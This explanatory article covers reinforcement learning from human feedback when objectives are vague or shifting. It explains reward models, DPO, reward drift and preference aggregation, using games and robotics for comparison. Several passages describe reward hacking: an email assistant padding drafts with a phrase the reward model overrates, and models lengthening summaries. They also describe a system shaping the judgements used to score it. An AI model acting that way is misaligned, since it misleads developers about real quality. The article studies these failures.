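# Reinforcement learning from feedback for language models when the objective is unclear or changes

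## How language models are trained from feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. It is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on a very large body of text. Developers use RLHF when people can recognise a good output but cannot write down a rule for it, which is true of much of what people ask chatbots to do. The method still needs a target, which may be vague and may change during training or after the model is in use.

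A language model assigns probabilities to text. As Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the model works with tokens, which are chunks of words. It predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeats this to produce a whole reply. Suppose an employee asks a company's email assistant to tell a supplier that some parts arrived late. The model could produce an enormous number of different emails, each with its own probability. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply to a request is called the policy.

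In reinforcement learning, the model produces several drafts, and each receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring drafts more probable and low-scoring drafts less so, and the process repeats with new drafts. Nobody has to write a correct response for the model to imitate. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) contrasts this with the earlier stages of training, which compare the model's prediction with an existing text at every token. In reinforcement learning, the reward arrives only when the output is complete, and it covers the whole output, so a draft's good opening and rude ending receive the same score.

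Classical reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that games often have a natural reward, such as a positive one for winning and a negative one for losing. An email to a supplier has no final score, so RLHF derives a reward by fitting a model to people's choices between outputs. Researchers had tried this idea on video games and simulated robots in 2017.

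### The three classic steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the training sequence that became standard. The researchers used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good replies. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict them token by token, using about 13,000 prompts. For the email assistant, the company would collect requests and the emails its better writers had sent in response.

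The next step is to train a reward model, which predicts how people would score an output. The contractors ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, so each ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then removed the last layer of a fine-tuned language model and trained the model to produce a single number for a prompt and a reply.

To get from rankings to numbers they needed an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same request, then

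P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give each output a 50% probability of being preferred. With a gap of 0.85, the higher-scoring output is preferred about 70% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice, so it is larger when the model assigned a high probability to the output the person rejected. With a gap of 0.85, the loss is about 0.36 if the person picked the higher-scoring output and about 1.21 otherwise.

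The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. It also treats everyone's choices as coming from a single hidden scale. A 70–30 split between two emails could come from people who all waver, or from 70% who firmly prefer one and 30% who firmly prefer the other. The fitted gap would be 0.85 either way.

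The probabilities can be quite accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic checked them against held-out comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness judgements were very well calibrated: responses given a 70% chance of being preferred were preferred close to 70% of the time. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly under-confident. The check covers outputs like those in the training data, and the researchers found significant failures once training pushed scores much higher.

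The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model. The objective is

maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a request, y is a reply that the policy π produces, and π₀ is a reference model, normally the one that came out of the imitation step. The first term favours replies that the reward model scores highly. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, averaged over many replies from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If β is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the reference to produce a particular reply, the penalty for that reply is 0.23 reward points.

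*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing departures from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The paper also gives the best possible policy, in which the probability of each reply is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two drafts, and their scores differ by 0.85. With β at 1, the best policy produces the better draft 2.3 times as often as the other, which matches the 70–30 split among the people who judged them. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 4,900 to 1, so the draft that three in ten people preferred almost never appears.

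Practice varies on how large to make the penalty for diverging from the original model. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts, varied the coefficient and found that optimising too hard against the reward model eventually made the summaries worse, an effect known as over-optimisation.

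The method worked despite its approximations. Ouyang and colleagues optimised the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Their labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Doing without the reward model

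The reinforcement learning step takes a lot of computation, because the model has to generate fresh replies throughout training while a separate reward model scores them. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs neither the fresh replies nor the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula for the best policy and solved it for the reward. The score of a reply then equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, plus a quantity that depends only on the request. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same request, so the extra quantity cancels. The resulting formula for people's choices contains the policy and the reference but no separate reward model.

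Training therefore becomes a classification problem of adjusting the policy until its own probabilities predict which reply people picked. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, and updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding single-turn dialogues. DPO is simpler but has the same objective, and it still relies on the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry assumption and the KL penalty. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO uses on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the model in training.

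Some tasks do not need human judgement. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, applied it to mathematics problems and to instructions where a program can check compliance. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines data as unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check an output against the right answer. By this definition, a whole-number answer is verifiable, as is a proof in a formal language that a computer can check, but a long proof in ordinary prose is not. For the email assistant, a program can confirm that a draft contains the order number and stays under 120 words, but not that it is tactful.

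### Post-training in late 2026

Developers now combine these methods over many rounds of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture from December, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR as the three methods of post-training. In each round, the model generates new replies, a reward model or an AI judge (a language model that grades outputs) scores them, and the developers update the model with PPO, DPO or rejection sampling, which trains the model only on the best-scoring replies. For several recent systems, developers also train a specialist model for each domain and then train a single final model to reproduce what the specialists do. For emails, a developer today might use a program to check the order number, an AI judge with a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) to check completeness, and a reward model fitted to employees' choices to score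 tone.

This training takes a large share of the computing budget. Lambert shows an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that, for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, initial training fell from 67% of compute at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. Individual models show the same trend. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as initial training for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, released in October 2026. GPU-hours exaggerate the shift somewhat, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips less fully. It is also hard to tell from these totals how much compute goes to learning from human feedback, since the largest runs train agents across roughly a million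 environments.

Another round of training does not necessarily use newer human judgements. If a developer scores this month's drafts with last year's reward model, the round adds no information about what people want this month. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a developer can keep collecting comparisons on the latest policy and fitting a new reward model to them. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week for about five weeks.

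### Unclear targets and moving targets

Suppose the company asks its managers what makes one email better than another. They mention courtesy and clarity, but they disagree when comparing two drafts, and none of them can say how much added courtesy would justify a longer message. The objective is unclear, but it may not be changing, since the same managers might give the same conflicting answers a year later.

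Now suppose the company decides that its emails are too long and that drafts should stay under 80 words. This target is clear enough for a program to check, but it has changed, so every comparison from before the decision reflects the old preference. Those judgements were right when people made them, so checking them more carefully would not help. For the unclear target, by contrast, newer judgements would be no better than the old ones.

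RLHF makes an unclear objective less of a problem, because people can choose the better of two drafts without defining what makes it better. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize", and they mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant. However, as OpenAI noted in its work on summarisation, training on comparisons can optimise for a well-defined notion of good behaviour but cannot determine what that notion should be.

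In the same project, OpenAI's labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, so its models learned to write to the maximum length allowed. People preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, but this fell to 65% when the researchers controlled for length, so length explained less than half of the model's advantage. If the labelers had later come to prefer short summaries, the reward model would still have given higher scores to long ones.

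### Three things that can move

A reward can also stop matching what people want when their preferences haven't changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how this happens: as training goes on, the policy's replies stop resembling the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become inaccurate. For example, the email assistant might start using a chatty style that appeared in none of the original comparisons, but the reward model would still have to score it.

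Training against a frozen reward does not always lead the policy to exploit the reward's errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers calibrated a reward on answers from four other models, froze it, and trained a small model against it for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, and there was no sign that the policy had found answers the reward scored too high. However, 100 steps is a short run, and the researchers could measure true accuracy because their questions had an answer key, which emails do not have.

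People's judgements can also change, as when the company turns against long emails. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this is close to unavoidable given enough time. A person who evaluates the same events twice, 80 years apart, will probably evaluate them differently. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as conditions change, call a change in what a system observes virtual drift and a change in the right response real drift. In an example from *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), a robot earns points for touching a certain object. Introducing a different object causes virtual drift, because the robot observes something new but the right response to the old object stays the same. If touching the old object now brings a penalty, the drift is real. An assistant that adopts a chatty style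 causes virtual drift for its reward model, while the 80-word rule causes real drift because it changes how the same email should be scored.

Finally, the system can influence the judgements used to score it. Employees who read the assistant's drafts every day may come to see its brisk, bulleted style as normal and rate anything else lower. In a chart of ratings over time, this could look exactly like the company changing its own mind, but the cause affects what a developer ought to do. The assistant serves the company well by following a decision the company reached by itself, but if it follows a taste it instilled, it has helped to set its own target. The three kinds of change can happen together, and in a product with many users they probably do.

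### What "reward drift" means

Writers use the term "reward drift" loosely. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), for instance, uses it for the distance between a reward model and an ideal reward that reflects values people share. That distance arises because any set of comparisons is limited and biased, so it exists from the start of training, even if nothing changes over time. It is better to call this distance error or bias, and to keep "reward drift" for a change over time in how well a reward signal tracks what people want, whatever the cause. All three movements above can produce reward drift in this sense. The narrower term "preference drift" means a change over time in people's own judgements of the same outputs.

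An unclear target and preference drift both differ from random noise in the labels. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so two people comparing the same replies in the same period chose differently in more than a quarter of cases. To tell noise from preference drift, the company could show the same employees the same pairs of emails in January and again in June. With noise alone, some answers would flip in each direction and the overall balance would stay roughly the same. If most of the flips favoured the shorter email, that would be drift. Collecting more labels in January would average out the noise, but it wouldn't show how preferences changed afterwards. Not all disagreement is noise, either. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, and part of that disagreement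 may come from the two groups applying different standards, which would be another case of an unclear target.

Reward hacking also differs from drift. It means raising the proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, in ways that do not serve what they want. Suppose the reward model happens to give extra points to any email that thanks the reader for their patience, and the assistant starts to put the phrase in every draft. Scores rise, but the emails get no better. Neither the company's wishes nor the reward model has changed. Conversely, a reward can go stale without the policy exploiting it. The two overlap when a policy moves towards replies that the reward model overrates. The reward then tracks people's wishes less and less well, which is drift, and the policy scores higher because of the error, which is hacking.

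Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish the same two failures, a learned reward that goes stale and one that a policy exploits. They observe that the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference model but fixes neither failure. When the reward is stale, the penalty may even make it harder for the policy to adapt. The reference model learned from the company's old, long emails, so once the company wants short ones, the penalty discourages the assistant from writing them.

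## How games and robotics differ from language tasks

Many RLHF methods come from earlier work on games and robots. Games can change a great deal during training, but the definition of winning rarely does. In robotics, a person can usually see whether the robot has done its job, although a computer often cannot. When a language model writes an email, people may disagree about what a good result is.

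The table compares typical cases. Its last column covers open-ended writing, such as the email assistant's drafts. Coding and mathematics are also language tasks, but they differ from open-ended writing.

| | Games | Robotics | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | The rules, often with extra points for intermediate gains | A person, a formula over sensor readings, or a model that watches the camera | People's comparisons, or a model that stands in for people |
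| Resetting and repeating | Cheap, with many copies running at once | Cheap in simulation, slow on real hardware | Cheap for drafts, impossible for a real reader's first reaction |
| Fidelity of simulation | Exact, because the game is its own simulator | Approximate, because hardware, lighting and cameras vary | Poor, because it would have to include the reader |
| Time before a score | Up to 45 minutes or so, with partial scores on the way | Often under a minute | Seconds or minutes for an opinion of the draft, perhaps weeks for its effects |
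| What changes during training | Opponents, value estimates, sometimes the rules | Objects, surroundings, value estimates | Outputs, reward models, people's standards |

### A changing game with a fixed goal

OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained from June 2018 to April 2019 to play the video game Dota 2, shows how much can change while the goal stays the same. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that the system made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting the many that its opponents abandoned.

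The team designed the reward once, at the start, from their own knowledge of the game. A win earned each hero 5 points. Because it is hard to tell from a win which of the 20,000 decisions mattered, the team also rewarded things that players generally agree are good, such as 0.006 points for each unit of gold, and deducted a point when a hero died. Destroying an enemy barracks earned 6 points, more than winning the game. The team reduced every reward except the one for winning by a further 40% for each ten minutes of play, so after 40 minutes destroying a barracks earned about 0.8 points.

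This was a proxy reward, and the system could in principle have learned to collect gold while losing. But the team would have found out, because the game's rules determine the winner. In a small test without the extra points, the system still learned to beat a scripted opponent consistently, though it needed much more practice.

The reward needed only minor tweaks, but almost everything else kept changing. The engineers enlarged the network and gave it new information and new actions, and Valve, the game's publisher, released versions with different items, abilities and maps. A major change came about every two weeks. Restarting training each time would have cost too much, so the team developed techniques they called surgery, which altered the network without losing its skill. For example, when they added units to a layer, they set the new units' outgoing connections to zero. The larger network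 then chose exactly the same actions as the old one, and further training could put the new units to use. The team performed over twenty surgeries in ten months and switched to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match.

A drawback of surgery became clear when the team later trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch on the final code and game version. Rerun used about a fifth as much computation and beat the original in over 98% of games. Some of that advantage came from lessons the team learned along the way, but the original had also stopped improving at a lower level of skill. Surgery also helps only while the goal stays the same, because it preserves the model's behaviour.

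### Moving targets inside the game

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with the latest version playing itself in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. An attack that worked one month could fail the next because the opponent had learned to defend against it. Its win rate against itself did not show whether it was improving, since a system that plays itself wins half its games however good it is. Berner and colleagues therefore rated it against a fixed set of reference agents.

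The value estimate also moves. This is a network's prediction of how much reward will follow from the current situation, and it lets the training algorithm judge a decision before the game is over. The estimate learns partly from itself. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, use a common version of the method to train robots. In simplified form, the value that the network learns to predict is

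target = R + γ × (estimated value of the next situation)

R is the reward collected in the meantime, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If R is zero, γ is 0.9 and the network's estimate of the next situation's value is 0.5, the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. After more training, that estimate might rise to 0.8, which raises the target to 0.72 even though the recorded move hasn't changed. To make the target change more smoothly, Zhao and colleagues compute it with a slowly updated copy of the network.

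In games, a fixed win condition makes it easier to learn from value estimates that keep changing and against opponents that keep improving. At the end of a game, the learning target is the actual result rather than an estimate of the next position's value. Learning the right values for final positions improves the targets for the positions just before them, and the correction spreads back through the game. Stronger opponents change which moves lead to a win, but not what counts as a win. Self-play can still cycle, with each new strategy beating only the one before it, but playing against older versions makes this less likely.

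In RLHF, even the final score is a reward model's estimate. If the human choices used to train that model are out of date, scoring a finished email does not correct the resulting error.

Old data can do harm even when the goal is fixed, because the policy keeps changing after the data is collected. In an early version of OpenAI Five's training, the games were sometimes several hours old by the time the network learned from them, and the resulting updates were often useless or destructive. In a smaller test, data only about eight policy versions old, a delay of a few minutes, slowed learning significantly.

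### Learning a goal from short clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. People can recognise a clean table, but the reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function may reward the wrong thing. If the function rewarded having fewer objects on the table, for instance, the robot could score well by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

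The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, learned the reward from people's comparisons instead, an approach later carried over to language models. Three processes ran side by side:

- The policy acted in a simulator or video game and learned to increase its predicted reward.
- A person watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called it a tie or declined to compare them.
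- A reward predictor learned from these answers.

The predictor gave each moment a reward, added up the rewards over a clip and compared the totals using the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. They trained several predictors and mostly asked the person to compare pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

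"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested learning from comparisons between clips on tasks with a known reward, which was hidden from the policy. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Depending on the task, people's answers ranged from half as efficient to just as efficient as automatic answers computed from the true reward. People's answers worked better than the automatic ones on a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where it stood upright. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

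Results on seven Atari video games were less consistent, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the policy beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

The researchers then trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time. They had no reward function to define a good backflip, so they used 900 comparisons instead, which they made themselves in under an hour. They lacked only the reward function, because the simulator could repeat the attempt as often as they liked.

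Normally the researchers collected comparisons throughout training, asking for many at the start and fewer later. In one test they collected them all at the start. The answers in this test came from the true reward, so they contained no human error or change of mind. Even so, in Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

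Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy encounters different situations as it learns, and that a reward predictor trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the early clips came from an untrained policy, which probably offered few examples of how to win a point. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just beforehand. This is virtual drift, because the policy's behaviour changed while the right way to judge it stayed the same. The problem was easy to spot because Pong keeps score. An email assistant with the same problem might have a high predicted reward and no other score to check it against.

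### Rewards for real robots

On a real robot, every attempt takes time and wears the hardware, and often someone has to put the objects back. Recent systems are designed to learn more from each attempt by using models that estimate the robot's progress from camera images.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC to compare two images and estimate how much closer the second is to the goal. They took the training labels from the timing of successful videos, assuming that later frames show more progress, so nobody had to define progress for tasks such as scooping rice or unfolding a mat. Going from frame 20 to frame 60 of a 100-frame video covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 0.5. Reversing the two frames gives a negative label.

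With VLAC's rewards, success on four real-world robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Before these attempts, the researchers had trained the policy on nearly 100 demonstrations by human operators. Extra human help during training raised success on some tasks to 100%. On the rice task, however, the robot reached 100% without this help and only 70% when training also replayed human demonstrations. Each of these final figures comes from just ten trials.

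Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, measured how much reward quality matters. They had 22 models grade progress from 1 to 5 in 2,831 robot videos. GPT-5's grades were off by 0.81 points on average, but by only 0.28 on one group of videos and 1.37 on another. The researchers' own model, RoboReward 8B, had the smallest average error, at 0.67. They then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and tested each result 20 times.

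| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The starting policy, the algorithm and the number of training steps were the same each time. The person reported only success or failure, while the models gave grades from 1 to 5, so their feedback is not perfectly comparable. With 20 trials, the difference between 80% and 90% could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 10% and 75%. Google had trained the Gemini model specifically for robotics, but its rewards barely helped with the toy.

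People can also correct a robot's movements directly. Zhao and colleagues built BEE, a system in which a large pretrained model proposes a movement, a smaller policy adjusts it, and an operator can take over at any time. Another model learns from these takeovers how an operator would correct a movement and how consistent the corrections are. When the task was to plug in a phone charger, corrections to the most variable joint varied about three times as much as those to the most consistent one. BEE keeps the policy closer to the operator's corrections where they are more consistent.

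BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across three real tasks and one simulated task. Two earlier methods, RLT and DSRL, achieved 57.5% and 42.1% with the same amount of robot data. On the charger task, RLT nearly matched BEE when it had about three times as much data. BEE sometimes needed a lot of help from a human operator, who controlled the robot for 65% of the steps while it was learning to align a piece of cloth with a frame.

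For three of BEE's four tasks, including the simulated one, the operator pressed a button to signal that the robot had succeeded. Only the cloth task was checked automatically, by a program that counted a success if the overlap between the cloth and the target area in the camera image was more than 85% of the total area the two covered. Still, the goals were clear. A charger is either in its socket or not, and the operator will probably judge it the same way next year. The difficulty was measuring success, whereas with the company's emails people also have to decide what success means.

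### Checking and repeating

Some tasks behave more like those in another column of the table. Writing a program that has to pass a set of tests is a language task, but training on it works much like training on a game, because the tests supply the reward and a developer can start a thousand attempts from identical copies of the code. Formal proofs in mathematics are similar. Cleaning a table is a robotics task, but it has something in common with writing an essay, because people differ on what is clean enough and nobody has a formula for it.

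It is more useful to ask whether a computer can check the result and whether a developer can easily repeat the attempt. A task can have one of these properties without the other. The simulated backflip was easy to repeat, but the researchers had no program to score it. A court case has a definite winner, but a developer can't rerun it. The email assistant can write a thousand drafts to the same supplier, but the supplier can read only one of them without having already seen another. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has said that a computer is easier to simulate than its user.

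The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that repeatable practice, or "grindability", is just as important as verifiability. His main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications. It is easy to check whether the model ordered the right item, yet as of June 2026 progress had been much slower than in coding. Patel attributes this to the difficulty of practicing on real websites, since Amazon would block a developer who sent a thousand agents through the same checkout. Developers have built copies of popular websites, but this took a lot of work. They can't copy an election or a new business, where the result may take years and there is no way to change one decision and try again.

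Computer use is weak evidence on its own, because Patel acknowledges other possible reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of good visual data in initial training and the large number of tokens that video takes up. Patel also expects rapid improvement once AI can build accurate copies of applications by itself. The robot experiments complicate the argument because Zhai and colleagues got large gains from 200 real attempts without a simulator. But their policy already had some skill, its reward measured progress throughout the task, and in one of their experiments an attempt took less than half a minute. Someone starting a business gets far fewer attempts and much less information about which decisions helped.

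Task length seems to matter less when attempts are repeatable. OpenAI Five learned from 45-minute games. The researchers calculated its horizon, or how far ahead it looked, by dividing the time per decision by 1 − γ, where a higher γ gives more weight to distant rewards. With 0.133 seconds per decision and γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. Raising γ kept improving play up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. They could extend the horizon this way because the system could play an enormous number of complete games.

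AI companies are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will also make models good at other kinds of work. Patel considers it an open question whether it will. Recent tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same article, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

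These results fit the idea that models improve most where developers can give them a reliable reward, but they don't prove it. The open-ended tasks may be harder, or developers may have spent less effort on them. The gap is also hard to measure, because METR's employees decided which evaluations were useful, and other experts might have chosen differently. If the employees' standards changed, the models' scores could change even if the models produced the same work.

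## What makes an objective ill-defined

With a well-defined objective, anyone could tell which of two emails is better without asking the person who set the objective. Objectives for open-ended writing can fail this test in four ways. People may recognise a good output without being able to say what makes it good. They may know what they want but have no way to check whether they got it. Different people may want different things. People may also form their standards only while judging. A single task can have all four problems, but they have different remedies, so it helps to test for them separately.

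### Goals that people can recognise but not state

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on post-training, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, and asks which is better. A reader can usually pick one, but writing a rule that would pick the better of any two goldfish poems is much harder.

To test for this, the company could show its managers 100 pairs of drafts, ask which draft in each pair is more tactful, and then ask them to write down the rule they used. Suppose they agree with one another on 90 pairs, and their rule is to apologise once and never blame the supplier. If a newcomer who follows the rule matches the managers on only 60 pairs, the rule leaves out much of what they respond to. The test depends on the managers agreeing, because otherwise they may have no shared goal.

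RLHF handles this problem best of the four. Lambert points out that people can reliably say which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

### Goals that people can state but not check

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) asked dietitians to write criteria for a model's dietary advice. One wrote that the advice should always encourage changes that people can maintain long term. The criterion is easy to understand, but nobody can tell from reading the advice whether a patient will still be following it in two years. A company that wanted emails that keep suppliers loyal would have the same trouble, because whether suppliers stay becomes clear only months later and also depends on prices.

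A goal is ill-defined, rather than just hard to measure, if people still couldn't say which output is better after learning every relevant fact, including facts about the future. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, makes this distinction using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home to care for his mother. Wang argues that the choice would stay hard even if the student knew exactly how much good he would do in each place. A minority of philosophers disagree and think that hard choices are hard only because people lack knowledge.

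By this test, supplier loyalty is a fairly well-defined goal. It causes similar trouble in training because the developer has to reward something else, such as a reader's guess about how the supplier will react. But the company can improve on that guess by following up with suppliers. Someone has to decide how much goodwill to give up for a faster delivery, because following up can't settle that question.

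People can also be bad at checking a goal that a computer checks easily. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people grading outputs had trouble judging whether each one was under a word limit. Their labels would be noisy even though the goal is clear.

### People who want different things

When raters disagree, the company could show each one the same pairs of drafts twice. If raters mostly repeat their own choices but differ from their colleagues, they want different things.

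A reward model usually receives the request and the reply but no information about who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the rater's instructions or even the day of the week.

One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The other 20% need the information to see how they could afford college. If mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each high-income student by 1 point and increases it for each low-income student by 10, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot ought to mention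 it. But users choose the reply without it 80% of the time, and a reward model fitted to the users' choices gives that reply the higher score.

With only two outputs, this is majority rule. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks outputs by Borda count, another voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another output. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any output any score.

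Borda count can produce a ranking that conflicts with both the average benefit and the majority preference. Suppose 60% of the company's employees handle claims against suppliers and 40% place routine orders. They compare three drafts of the email about late parts: one with a full delivery record, one that is polite and short, and one that is curt. The benefits in this table are invented.

| Draft | Benefit to claims staff (60%) | Benefit to ordering staff (40%) | Average benefit | Borda count |
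|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Polite and short | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Curt | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

The full draft wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The polite draft wins only 40% of its comparisons with the full one but all of its comparisons with the curt one. Its average is therefore 70%, which gives it the highest score, even though the full draft has by far the highest average benefit. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices puts the polite draft about 0.3 points ahead of the full one, so the reward model predicts that 58% of employees would choose the polite draft over the full one, when only 40% would.

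A better algorithm could not reliably fix this, because the choices don't show how much people care. If the full draft were worth 3 points to the claims staff instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but its average benefit would be 1.8 and the polite draft really would be best. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons sometimes contain too little information to rank outputs by average benefit.

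Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the claims staff falsely ranked the curt draft above the polite one, the polite draft's Borda count would fall to 40% and the full draft would win.

Hidden differences are not always harmful. If individual tastes vary around the average independently and in the same way for every output, the fitted ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit. That might be roughly true of employees' tastes in greetings, but it isn't true of the Pell Grant, where a minority has far more at stake. Average benefit isn't always the right target either, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

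They also looked for the problem in real data, the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but a reward model trained on all of them doesn't receive information about which criterion was used for each. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one. A model trained only on harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher for 4% of the prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons and 25% for one trained on both.

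Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. The range is wide when raters seem to be applying different standards. Ranking replies by the bottom of the range cut the 25% figure to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can detect that something is missing from the data, but a person still has to find out what it is and decide whose standard should count.

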